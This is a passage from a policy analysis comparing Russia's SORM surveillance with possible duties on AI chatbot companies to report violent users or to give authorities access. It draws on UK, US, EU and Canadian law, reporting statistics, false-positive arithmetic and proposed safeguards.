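Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 already lets the home secretary give a telecommunications operator a "technical capability notice", which requires it to maintain the ability to carry out warrants. This can include removing encryption that the operator itself has applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the operator may not reveal it without permission. The authorities still need a separate warrant or authorisation to obtain anyone's data.

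The best-known notice became public through a leak in February 2025, when The Washington Post reported that the Home Office had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups, including those of users outside Britain. Apple could not read backups protected by its optional Advanced Data Protection feature because only the users had the keys. Two weeks after the report, Apple withdrew the feature in Britain without confirming that it had received a notice.

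Apple also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. That August, the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October, the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice limited to British users' data.

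Unlike a Russian operator during a SORM search, Apple knew what the government wanted, could refuse to weaken the feature worldwide and could take the matter to a tribunal. But British users would have known almost nothing about the dispute without the leak.

The British power could probably also apply to AI companies. The act's definition of a communication includes signals between "a person and a thing", which seems to cover a prompt to a chatbot. Apple had to remove a feature that people used, but an AI company that received a notice might be able to comply by adding a search tool to its own servers, without changing anything its customers could see.

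## What have existing duties to report users shown?

American banks and internet companies have had to report some customers to the authorities since the 1990s. The European Union's Digital Services Act has required most online services to report threats to life since February 2024. These laws are the best available guide to what would happen if AI companies had to report dangerous users.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

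American internet companies report child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit, runs it and passes the reports to police in the United States and abroad. Section 2258A of the federal criminal code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires a company to report as soon as reasonably possible after it gains "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence. Since 2024 the offences have included child sex trafficking and enticing a child online. If someone only seems to be planning an offence involving abuse images, the company may report it but doesn't have to. A large company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that.

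The statute doesn't mention telling the user. It lets a company disclose the information in a report only to the police, to NCMEC or in response to legal process, so telling the user what it sent would probably break the law. If prosecutors charge the user, the defence can obtain the report. The company must keep the reported material for a year.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports received in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies. NCMEC passed about 53,000 to the police as urgent, or one in 400. It says it referred more than 18.8 million reports and classed more than 4.5 million as "informational" because they contained too little to act on or concerned widely shared images. Those two figures add up to more than the year's total, so they can't give a reliable percentage. A referral means only that the police had enough information to start work, and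 the report doesn't give the number that led to an arrest.

Making reports compulsory can greatly increase their number. Online platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023, when reporting it was voluntary, and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC believes the 2025 figure is closer to the real scale of the crime. That may be right, but some of the increase could come from companies reporting doubtful cases to be safe. The number of children the police found would be better evidence.

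AI companies already send far more child abuse reports than they receive government requests for data. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, up from 75,027 a year earlier, and received 794 government requests in the same six months. Several reports can concern one user, so the number of users reported is smaller. Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. About 84 per cent came from hash matching, in which a program compares a file's numerical fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a program trained to recognise new abuse images. Only 193 concerned things like grooming, trafficking or imminent danger to a child, which are much closer to what a duty to report violent users would cover.

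### Reports that were thin or wrong

In 2025 Amazon's AI division sent the CyberTipline more than 1.1 million reports that contained nothing the police could act on. It was scanning its AI training data and reporting files that seemed to match known abuse images. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the reporting form has a single "Generative AI" box, which Amazon ticked on about 380,000 reports in the first half of the year. Journalists and politicians took these for a flood of AI-generated abuse images, but Amazon says none of the material was AI-generated.

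An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had deliberately set its matching threshold low, "which yields a high percentage of false positives". NCMEC learned this only in January 2026. The reports didn't include the files, so NCMEC staff couldn't check them.

Amazon was an extreme case, but other companies' reports often lacked detail too. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 133,000 other AI-related reports in 2025 that didn't explain how anyone had used AI, roughly a third of the AI-related reports that Amazon did not send. Among companies that made at least 100 reports of any kind, NCMEC named twelve whose reports mostly failed to show where the offence had happened. They included xAI and Character Technologies, which offers chatbot characters. The statute allows this because it leaves the contents of a report to the company's "sole discretion".

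Amazon's false matches were in training data, so they probably didn't lead police to investigate anyone. In August 2022, Kashmir Hill described a more harmful mistake in The New York Times, involving a San Francisco father she called only Mark. In February 2021 his toddler's genitals were swollen, and a nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation. Mark took them on his phone, which copied them to Google's servers. Google's software flagged them, and Google closed his account and reported him.

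The police got a warrant for everything Google held on Mark, including his searches, messages, photographs and location history. An investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark learned of the investigation that December, when an envelope arrived from the police. The investigator had tried to reach him earlier, but Google provided both his phone number and his email address, and neither worked any more. Google still refused to restore his account.

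Google's staff reviewed the photographs but did not prevent the mistake. The nurse's request cleared Mark, but it was not visible in the photographs. A judge reading the warrant application would have had the same difficulty.

Users can correct some mistakes if the company tells them. Anthropic upheld 42,000 of the 398,000 appeals it received against account bans in the first half of 2026, or about one in ten. Those bans cover many kinds of rule-breaking, so the figure is weak evidence of how often reports to NCMEC are wrong.

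### Banks' reports of suspicious transactions

American banks report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. The federal rule, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, requires a bank to file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of at least $5,000 if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules. The bank must also report a transaction that is out of character for the customer and has no reasonable explanation. It normally has 30 days to file, or 60 if it needs time to identify a suspect, and it keeps a copy for five years.

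A bank must not tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report. But FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with the banking regulators in September, confirms that staff may discuss the transaction itself. They can ask where the money came from, or say they are closing the account because they suspect fraud. An AI company under a similar rule could ask a user what an alarming message meant. This might clear up a misunderstanding, but it would also warn a user who really was dangerous.

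Banks and other financial businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 financial year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The evidence on their usefulness is mixed. Of the investigations that the tax service's criminal investigators opened that year, 11.7 per cent began with a report from a bank or other business. This is a share of investigations, so it doesn't show how many reports were useful. The FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" such reports, but it may already have been investigating those people. Most users who answered a FinCEN survey found the data valuable, though FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the results less useful.

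Anthony (2026) makes the critics' case in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He estimates that the tax investigators opened 2,631 cases in 2025, of which about 275 began with a report. Based on FinCEN's percentages, those 275 began with suspicious activity reports, about one case for every 17,000 such reports filed. His comparison with 28.7 million is unfair because most of those reports are filed automatically for large cash transactions, suspicious or not. He also leaves out cases that other agencies opened. Even so, a suspicious activity report rarely seems to start an investigation.

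The reports are more useful as a database. Tax investigators searched them in 94 per cent of their cases, and all agencies together ran 63.9 million searches in the year. Anthony argues that the police could instead get a warrant for a suspect's records. The reply is that a central database can reveal accounts that a warrant sent to a single bank would miss. But the database also lets officials search without a judge's approval and without the bank knowing. A central collection of reported chatbot conversations would allow the same kind of search, even though the AI companies had chosen what to put in it.

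Banks have good reasons to file when in doubt. The rule protects a bank from being sued over a report, while failing to file can lead to large penalties. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties for breaches of the reporting and anti-money-laundering laws in 2025. A bank risks almost nothing by reporting an innocent customer, who may never find out.

Reporting thresholds can also stay in place long after they stop making sense. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a threshold unchanged since 1972. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted roughly 167 million of these reports from 2014 to 2023. It found that law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4 per cent of them in FinCEN's system (RegReport, *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports*, 2024). Adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number of reports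 by at least 90 per cent. In April FinCEN (2026) proposed judging banks' programmes by how well they fight crime rather than by technical compliance, and acknowledged that the existing rules set no standard for effectiveness.

### Europe's duty to report threats to life

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act is the closest of these duties to the one people have proposed for AI companies. A hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the EU country concerned. If it can't tell which country that is, it must inform the authorities where it is based, or Europol, the EU's police agency. Article 18 neither requires nor forbids telling the user.

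Nobody has published a total for these reports. The act lists what companies must count in their yearly transparency reports, such as official orders, complaints and their own moderation decisions, but the list doesn't include reports to the police. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* follows these categories and doesn't give the number of Article 18 reports OpenAI made, if any. The letter treats ChatGPT as one of the services for which OpenAI must publish data under the act, while Anthropic's reports cover only certain features of Claude, but neither choice settles whether a chatbot is a hosting service.

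The European Commission is now asking companies, police and courts how they apply Article 18, according to *EC consultation on the application of Article 18 of the DSA*, a notice from UKE, Poland's telecoms regulator. Until the Commission publishes the answers, no one can use Europe's experience to show that a duty to report threats works or that it floods the police.

### When does a company search on the state's behalf?

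The Fourth Amendment restricts the American government, not private companies. If a company searches its own servers for its own reasons, it can generally give the police what it finds, and they can look at the same material without a warrant. But if the government makes the company search, courts may treat the company as the government's agent. Scanning every customer's files would then be a government search without a warrant, and judges could exclude the evidence.

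This explains why Section 2258A requires a company to report abuse material it knows about but explicitly does not require it to monitor users or look for such material. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Yahoo and Facebook had searched a user's accounts for their own reasons, and that the duty to report what they found did not make them government agents. If Congress added a duty to search, it could endanger convictions, because courts might then treat the companies as government agents.

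The Fourth Amendment may apply even if a law does not require companies to scan. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), some of the federal rules at issue allowed railways to test workers for drugs and alcohol but did not require it. The Supreme Court still applied the Fourth Amendment, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted to share the results. A law that urged AI companies to scan for threats and gave them immunity for doing so might closely resemble those rules.

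Two other cases concern searches made after a company reports what it found. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email, and AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC. An analyst there opened the email and all four attachments. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote the opinion, which held that NCMEC was a governmental body or at least acting as the government's agent, and that it had searched further than AOL had. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google reported four images that its software had matched, though no employee had opened them. A police officer looked at them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit held that this was an unlawful search, because the officer learned more by looking than Google had from the match.

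Other appeals courts disagree. The Fifth Circuit in 2018 and the Sixth in 2020 allowed officers to open matched files because a match makes the contents almost certain. The Second Circuit agreed with *Wilson* in *United States v. Maher* (2024) but admitted the evidence because the officer had acted in good faith. Ackerman's conviction stood for the same reason.

Under these rulings, if an OpenAI employee has read a threatening chatbot conversation, the police can probably read what the employee read without a warrant. If only software has flagged the conversation, police in California and the other Ninth Circuit states would probably need a warrant first. Courts that let police open matched files without a warrant might still require one here, because a program's guess that someone sounds violent is much less certain than a match with a known image.

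Without a duty to search, a company can avoid having to report by not looking. More than 2,000 companies have registered with the CyberTipline, but just over 300 reported anything in 2025, and five of them sent over three-quarters of the reports. Many of the others may have had nothing to report, but that's hard to know unless they search.

### Why most alarms would be false

In a hypothetical example, an AI company has one billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. A program checks each user once. It catches 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the other users.

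The program flags 900 planners, but it also flags about 100,000 innocent people, or 0.01 per cent of nearly a billion. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is right, even though the program is very accurate, because planners are extremely rare.

Suppose employees read every flagged conversation and dismiss 95 per cent of the false flags, but also 20 per cent of the true ones. The company could also raise the program's threshold, so that it catches only half the planners but flags just one innocent person in 100,000.

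| Method | Planners reported | Innocent people reported | Share of reports that are right | Planners missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% | 100 |
| Program and human review | 720 | 5,000 | 13% | 280 |
| Higher threshold alone | 500 | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| Higher threshold and human review | 400 | 500 | 44% | 600 |

Human review helps the most here. At ten minutes each, reading all 100,900 conversations would take about 17,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people, which a large company could easily afford. If the company also raises the threshold, nearly half its reports are right, but it misses 600 of the 1,000 planners, including people who are careful about what they type.

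The real results would probably be worse. A company checks conversations rather than users, so the program has hundreds of chances to wrongly flag someone who writes to a chatbot every day. The false flags that remain at a higher threshold are also the most convincing, so reviewers would dismiss fewer of them.

Whether 13 per cent is good enough depends on what the police do next. A false report does limited harm if an officer checks a database and finds no weapons or previous incidents, but it can do serious harm if armed officers go to the home of someone who was writing a thriller.

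### Should companies have to report threats?

Robert Diab, a law professor in British Columbia, argues in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that AI companies know too little to predict violence. Professionals who assess threats also look at a person's psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons, while a chatbot company has only fragments of conversation. He expects that a legal duty would lead companies to report ambiguous cases to avoid liability, which the police would then have to sort out. People might also stop discussing difficult feelings with a chatbot if they thought it could lead to a police report. He would prefer that the government and the companies agree on voluntary standards.

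The experience of banks and of Amazon supports Diab's point about over-reporting. His point about context is weaker than it looks, because the police often have the information that the company lacks. Diab notes that before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, officers had been to the user's home several times over her mental health and had once seized guns there. A report from OpenAI that meant little on its own might have meant a great deal to police when combined with that history.

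In paNOW's *Federal officials express 'disappointment' after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026), Emily Laidlaw, research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, says the police can't receive every suspicion and that requiring companies to send them all is "just not workable". But she wants a narrowly written law that requires companies to report a serious concern about people's safety, even when the danger isn't imminent. Such a law would be hard to word because "serious concern" could mean 500 reports or 100,000.

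In *Closing the Reporting Gap*, published in a Minnesota law journal, Van Dort argues for a mandatory reporting system modelled on the CyberTipline. Without one, she argues, users and the public depend on each company's judgment. Under her proposal, companies would send threats to a tipline, where independent experts would decide which ones the police should see. This would take a hard decision away from companies that have a commercial interest in it. She accepts that the system might not resolve a borderline case like Tumbler Ridge, but it would at least require companies to report clear threats.

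Diab answers that experts would still read fragments without context, and that companies would still have to scan everyone's conversations to find those fragments. Police and medical records could give the experts context, but strangers might then open a person's medical file over a misunderstood short story.

The volume of reports is also a practical problem for Van Dort's model. She would require companies to report serious threats that their algorithms flag. In the invented example, that could mean sending the tipline all 100,900 flags instead of the 5,720 left after human review. NCMEC handles millions of reports partly because software recognises images its staff have already labelled. Threats are mostly new text, so someone would have to read each one.

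She also writes that a CyberTipline report must include the complete communication, but the statute leaves this to the company. A law on threats would do better to adopt the rule she describes. If companies were required to have an employee read each conversation before reporting it, and to send enough of it for someone else to judge, Amazon's method of mass reporting would be illegal. The police would get fewer reports, and an expert could more often tell a threat from a scene in a novel. However, the company would have to hand over more of an innocent user's writing each time it was wrong.

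## Which features of SORM would an AI monitoring law share, and what would prevent that?

A government could adopt some of SORM's features without the others. The table compares SORM with four ways authorities could learn what someone typed to a chatbot. The last column is based on Parliament of Canada's *Lawful Access Act, 2026* (2026), the text of Bill C-22 that the House of Commons passed in June. The duty to report is the kind some people proposed after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but neither of Canada's two bills contains such a duty.

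| | SORM | US warrant served on an AI company | Voluntary referral | Duty to report | Capability order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the target? | An officer | The police, if a judge agrees | The company | The company, using a threshold in the law | An officer, under a separate authorisation |
| Who sees the warrant? | The judge and the agency | The judge, the police and the company | There is none | There is none | The company too, if its staff handle each request |
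| Who controls the equipment? | The security service | The company | The company | The company | Regulations or a secret order would decide |
| Who has a record of access? | At most, the agency | The company and the police | The company and the police | The company and the police | Regulations could require a record |
| What does metadata need? | A judge's decision for call records, probably none for some business records | A subpoena or court order | Nothing, if the company includes it | Nothing, if the report includes it | Usually a judge's order |
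| Does the user find out? | Mainly by accident or at a trial | Often, unless a judge forbids it | If the company chooses | If the law allows it | Not about the order |
| Who can object? | Nobody at the time | The company, and the user if told | The company can decline to refer | The company, at the risk of a penalty | The company, in the Federal Court |

A law that made voluntary referrals compulsory would change few of these answers. The company would still know what it had sent, but it could no longer choose not to report a doubtful case, and the law might bar it from telling the user.

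### Reports that no judge has seen

In one respect, a duty to report protects people less than Russian law does on paper. An FSB officer who wants to read someone's messages needs a judge's decision, within 48 hours at the latest, but police who receive a report don't need one because the company has already sent them the messages. Luke Neilson, of a Canadian civil liberties group, objects in an Epoch Times article that this would let police read private communications they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. Bill C-22 would make such material easier to use, since one aim of its first part is to clarify that officers may receive and act on certain information that people volunteer.

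Under a duty to report, however, an officer receives only what the company sends him about users it thinks may be dangerous. He cannot look up his former wife, as he could from a SORM terminal.

How much the police learn therefore depends on what the company includes in the report. If it attaches the whole account because of one alarming evening, the police could also get two years of conversations about a marriage and an illness. A judge could have limited a warrant to certain dates and subjects. A law that required companies to report only the alarming passage would avoid most of this problem.

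### How close a capability order comes to SORM

Bill C-22 puts several checks on ministerial orders. The minister must first hear the company's views, and the Intelligence Commissioner must find the minister's reasoning reasonable. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which reviews the work of Canada's security services, receives a copy of the order. An order lasts two years at most, and the company can ask the Federal Court to review it after giving the minister 15 days' notice. The commissioner has to approve the order, but no court does so beforehand, and OpenMedia, a Canadian campaign group, says companies face "no independent judicial check" before they must comply.

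All these checks apply to building the tool. Other laws govern each use of it, and the bill doesn't say whether the company would see each use. As the Government of Canada stresses, the bill gives the police and the intelligence service no new authority to intercept communications. SORM equipment doesn't give the FSB any legal authority either, but it gives officers the technical means to act without it.

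The bill's wording suggests that company staff would operate the equipment. Cabinet could regulate the devices that core providers install, use and operate, and the security clearances of employees who help handle requests. Such clearances would be unnecessary if the government meant to keep employees out of the process. But the regulations could also cover capabilities for "providing access to such information to authorized persons", which would include a search page that officers used from their own desks.

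In *Ottawa Reboots Its Lawful Access Bill*, Diab described the earlier version of the act as giving police "a direct means of accessing" data once they had authorisation. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, warns in its submission *(Un)forced Errors* that the government could make providers embed surveillance tools in their services. Both describe what the law would permit, but Cabinet has yet to write the regulations, and the bill's list of core providers is still empty.

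The bill's definition of an electronic service is broad enough to cover chatbots. Justice Minister Sean Fraser told reporters that the bill was aimed at what were "effectively cell phone companies, internet service providers", according to Global News, but a court would give more weight to the definition than to his summary.

The bill also preserves existing agreements between companies and the authorities and allows new ones. Police in Poland obtained direct access to metadata through confidential agreements of this kind. An AI company could make a similar agreement without any order, although officers would still need legal authority for each search.

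A company that disobeyed a ministerial order could face a penalty of up to C$250,000, and each day would count as a separate violation. Penalties could reach about C$91 million a year, which a large AI company could afford but a small one could not.

A capability order would closely resemble SORM if the authorities operated the equipment, the company could not see each use, and customers did not know the equipment existed. Bill C-22 would normally keep customers from knowing. It leaves who operates the equipment and whether the company can see each use to regulations and orders.

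### From reporting to direct access

A duty to report could also become more like SORM through later amendments that might each look modest. Some of the necessary steps already appear in bills, while others are hypothetical.

**State-supplied detection rules.** An AI company normally decides what its software looks for. A government could instead supply the rules, as a list of phrases or a watchlist of people. If the list came in coded form, the company's software could find matches, but its staff could not read the entries. The company would then search its customers' conversations without knowing why, and could not tell whether a list of bomb-making terms had grown to include the name of a protest group.

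No known proposal would impose such a list on chatbot conversations. Canada's Bill C-34 comes closest, though only for images. Osler notes that regulations may require technology to stop people uploading child sexual abuse material, and such technology often compares files with a list of known images. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* also mentions the bill's guidance on contacting the police, but that guidance would not specify what a company should search for. Section 52, which lets the regulator prescribe measures for users who express violent intentions, might be broad enough to include detection rules. In the United States, a compulsory list would probably turn the company's search into a government search under the Fourth Amendment.

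**A live feed of flagged accounts.** Software could send every flagged account to the police immediately, without an employee reading it. The company would know the feed existed, but nobody there would decide whether a particular user belonged in it. The police would receive the false alarms that a reviewer would have dismissed. They could also store the feed and search it later for unrelated reasons, and the company could not see those searches.

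This step is hypothetical outside Russia, whose first draft AI law would have gone further by putting large AI services under SORM.

**Compulsory retention.** Bill C-22 does allow the government to require core providers to keep metadata for up to six months. A ministerial order could extend the duty to other providers. The rules could not require companies to keep content, web browsing history or social media activity, and cabinet would have to be satisfied that each category of metadata was essential to investigations. The exclusion of content probably also covers safety flags, since a flag marked "violence" would reveal what the user had discussed, but the bill doesn't mention them.

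The Canadian government's first attempt, Bill C-2, did not include retention. By November 2026, according to Geist, one senator was calling retention "the whole purpose of this legislation". A senior police officer told the same committee that it was "problematic" if a company said that collecting metadata did not fit its business model. The Canadian rule is still much narrower than Russia's, which also covers content.

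Bill C-34 would require companies to retain content only on social media. According to the text from the Parliament of Canada, a company that removes a post inciting violence or terrorism would have to keep the post and related data for a year, then normally destroy them. Extending this rule to chatbots would take a small change to the wording, but it would have a larger effect on privacy because most chatbot conversations were never public.

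**A ban on disclosure** is the most common of the four steps. Bill C-22 still bans revealing a ministerial order unless the minister or another legal rule permits it. British capability notices and American banks' suspicious activity reports come with similar bans. Bill C-34 has no such ban for chatbots.

If the law bans a company from revealing that it has built a search tool, millions of customers cannot take the tool into account when deciding whether to keep using the service. A ban on revealing a single report affects one person, who cannot correct a mistake in it. There is often good reason to keep a report secret for some time, but permanent secrecy about a tool's existence is harder to justify, since a criminal learns little from knowing that the police can search a chatbot company's records with a warrant.

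### Do independent courts make the comparison misleading?

Supporters of these laws can object that the comparison overlooks the main problem in Russia, the state itself. Judges and prosecutors there do little to restrain the security services, and an operator that checked warrants would seldom dare to challenge one. Canada has independent judges, a free press and a parliament that amends bills. In the House of Commons debate on Bill C-22, published by openparliament.ca, a speaker said that getting a subscriber's details would be "court-supervised at every step". The speaker added that some investigations had gone cold because companies that received valid orders had no technical means of obeying them.

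The Government of Canada's background paper *Supporting Authorized Access to Information Act* (2026) says that, outside voice telephony, providers currently help the authorities build such capabilities only if they choose to. If a judge has approved a search for a kidnapper's location, it is hard to defend letting the result depend on a company's choice of software.

Much of this objection is right. The same capability order would be less dangerous in Canada than in Russia, because a Canadian court is more likely to rule against the government and the government is more likely to obey. Sweden's inspectorate also shows that a democracy can replace the provider with another outside check.

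A court can rule only on the cases that reach it, so an honest judge offers little protection if officers search a company's records themselves and nobody outside the agency can see the search. Russian law also has good rules. The European Court of Human Rights noted that the 1995 statute forbids officers to use surveillance in the interests of a political party, but outsiders had no reliable way to find out whether officers obeyed.

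Democracies have had similar problems, as in the Polish case. ICLMG (2026), a coalition of Canadian civil liberties groups, cites a CBC News report from March on how the RCMP spied on Indigenous organisations. That case is evidence that independent courts do not always keep police surveillance within proper limits, although a provider's check might not have prevented it either.

Legal protection also varies between democracies, so Canadian courts could strike down a rule that British courts would have to apply. The Canadian Bar Association's *Bill C-22, Lawful Access Act, 2026* points out that Britain, Australia and New Zealand have no constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, and argues that their surveillance laws are therefore a poor justification for a Canadian one.

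The debate over Bill C-22 is another reason not to rely on general trust in institutions. The government opposes the Senate's requirement that each obligation be necessary and proportionate. Geist (2026), in *No Compromise*, reports that several police groups also rejected this requirement, dismissed a shorter retention period and urged senators to pass the bill unchanged. They may believe that existing safeguards are enough, but they are asking the public to take that on trust.

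Independent courts therefore make abuse less likely and easier to put right once someone discovers it, but they don't make it easier to discover. A country with such courts has more to gain from logs, notice and outside checks than Russia does, because its courts would act on any abuse these revealed.

### Safeguards, and what they cost

The two kinds of law need different safeguards. A duty to report mainly lacks review by a judge, while a secret capability order may leave nobody outside the agency able to see each search.

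**Published thresholds and totals.** Geist argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that Tumbler Ridge showed that companies' rules were too secret. Canada's AI minister had to summon OpenAI's executives to find out how they decided when to call the police. Geist would require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and how many disclosures they make to the authorities each year. If the standards were too strict, the government could develop common ones. He opposes lowering thresholds or extending reporting duties to every company that handles people's writing.

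Publication restores the check that public statistics provide. If one company reported 40 users in a year and a similar company reported 9,000, a regulator would know to ask about the difference. Publication wouldn't delay reports in an emergency, but some dangerous users might learn to stay below the reporting threshold. A company could limit that risk by describing its standard in general terms and keeping its software's settings private.

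Bill C-34 includes much of what Geist wants, though it lets a company state that it has no criteria. *Between 988 and 911*, a report on violent planning, proposes going further by requiring companies to maintain, disclose and follow an escalation policy. A company that ignored its own policy could then be breaking the law, even if nobody was hurt.

**An independent triage body**, like Van Dort's tipline, would use trained threat assessors to decide which conversations the police should see. Future of Good's *Danger was flagged, but not reported* supports such a body, together with binding thresholds, partly to avoid sending armed police in response to every alarm. Robert Diab credits the idea to other commentators and doesn't think it would solve the main problem. He compares the body to the Canadian agency that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions and decides which to pass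 on.

With a triage body, someone outside the police would again decide whether content reaches them. The body would be less independent than a judge but could work faster and would know more about threats. It would not reduce the scanning that Diab objects to. It would also collect a lot of sensitive writing, so it would need strict deletion rules. If its staff came on loan from the police and expected to return, it would have the same weakness as Bulgaria's surveillance bureau.

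Triage would delay reports to the police, perhaps by an hour in an urgent case if assessors work through the night. A company should therefore be able to call the police directly about an attack that seems minutes away, and tell the triage body afterwards.

**Police would need a warrant for anything beyond the company's first report, except in an emergency.** That report would contain the alarming passage, enough of the surrounding conversation to make sense of it, and the user's identity. The company would preserve the rest of the account without handing it over.

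This limits how much writing companies hand over without a judge's review, and delays the police by only the few hours it takes to get a warrant. It also discourages companies from sending everything to protect themselves. No bill is known to set out this rule for AI companies' reports, but it would require few new procedures, since OpenAI already preserves accounts while agencies apply for a court order.

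Whenever someone searched or disclosed an account, the system would record the time, the account, the officer and the number of the warrant or report in a log. Each entry would also contain a numerical fingerprint calculated from the previous entry. If anyone later changed or deleted an entry, the fingerprints after it would no longer match. The company and the agency would each keep a copy of the log, so neither could rewrite the whole log unnoticed.

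An inspector could then compare the log with the courts' records. If the log showed 214 searches in March and the courts had issued warrants for 212, the inspector would ask about the other two. Russia's rules made this check impossible for SORM. Writing an entry takes a fraction of a second, so logging would barely slow a search. The greater risk is to secrecy, because the log lists people under suspicion, but the company's copy could be encrypted so that only the inspector could open it.

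Bill C-22 would let cabinet make rules about companies' record-keeping, but it doesn't require a log of each use of a surveillance capability. Requiring one would do more than any other single amendment to distinguish a capability order from SORM, although a log would not reveal a false reason for a search, or a search made through equipment that bypassed the log.

The authorities would tell a user about a report or search once doing so could no longer harm the investigation. A judge could postpone the notice for a fixed period, and the police would have to give reasons for each extension. The user is often the only person who can explain that an apparent threat was a line from a play. Delayed notice lets the user ask for the file to be corrected or deleted, though it comes too late to prevent an unnecessary police visit.

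The police would lose some secrecy if people were notified that their conversations had been read. Someone who received a notice might work out that a relative had also spoken to the police, so the notice should describe what the company sent and leave out other sources. Notice should also go to people who were monitored lawfully.

A company should have the right to challenge a demand, and so should a user who has been notified of it. According to Diab, Bill C-22 gives recipients ten days to challenge certain orders for data, twice as long as Bill C-2 would have allowed. Ten days is enough for a large company with lawyers on staff, but short for a small one that has never received such an order.

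A company's challenge to an order can delay an investigation, though the company can preserve the data in the meantime. Companies also have their own interests, so they may fight an order that would be expensive to obey but comply without objection when an order would harm a single user. If the user cannot yet be told about the case, a court could appoint a security-cleared lawyer to argue on the user's behalf.

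Outside auditors should read a sample of the conversations a company reported and a sample of those it flagged but did not report. This would reveal needless reports and missed threats. The auditors should also check what the police did with the material and have the power to order its deletion.

The audits in Bill C-22 are mostly of companies. An official can order a provider to audit its own compliance, and inspectors can enter business premises without a warrant and copy electronic data. The minister must publish an annual report with the number of ministerial orders. The minister can redact the public version, but the review agency and a committee of parliamentarians receive the full one. Geist reports that the Senate committee voted 7 to 6 to add an annual report on orders for subscriber information. These figures would be useful, but an auditor could not tell from them whether an officer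 had a good reason for a particular search.

An audit happens afterward, so it doesn't delay urgent cases. It costs money and lets more people read private conversations, but a few cleared auditors with access to a random sample would intrude less than a police database that thousands of officers could search.

### One conversation under two laws

Suppose Daniel, a warehouse worker in Halifax, has just lost his job. For three evenings he tells a chatbot that he wants to make his managers pay. On the third, he asks when the night shift ends and how far a hunting rifle can shoot, and the chatbot provider's software flags him at 11 p.m. His account also contains two years of conversations about his depression, his divorce and a colleague's plan to start a union.

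Under a hypothetical law without safeguards, the software immediately sends the whole account to a police database, and the company may never tell Daniel. An officer finds his report among 300 others that night. If he is dangerous and she opens his report first, the police have the advantage of being able to act almost immediately, but they lose most of that advantage if she has to read 200 others before his.

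Suppose she sends armed officers, who find a drunk and embarrassed man with no rifle. The police take no further action, but his conversations stay in the database. A year later, another officer preparing for a protest at the warehouse searches for the colleague's name and reads about the union. He doesn't need a warrant, the company cannot see the search, and neither Daniel nor his colleague hears about it. The company originally chose, through its software, what to report, but it is shut out of this later search as thoroughly as a Russian operator would be.

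Under a law with all the safeguards, an employee reads the flagged conversation first. By 11.20 she has sent the conversations from the three evenings and Daniel's name to the triage body and preserved the rest of the account. An assessor there asks the police whether Daniel has a firearms licence, learns that he does, and refers the case to them at 11.50. Two officers visit him that night.

If they find a loaded rifle and a map of the warehouse, they can arrest him and ask a judge for his other conversations from the past month. The judge has no reason to include the ones about his divorce. If they find no rifle and no plan, they offer him the number of a crisis team and close the case. The triage body deletes his conversations after a fixed period. Six months later, Daniel receives a letter describing what the company sent, and he can complain if he thinks it was unfair. The officer preparing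 for the protest finds nothing about the union, because the company never sent those conversations.

The referral takes 50 minutes longer under this law. If Daniel had written that he was already in the warehouse car park, the employee would have had to call the police at once. She might also have mistaken him for a novelist and not referred him. Under the law without safeguards, he would have been reported anyway, but so would many novelists.
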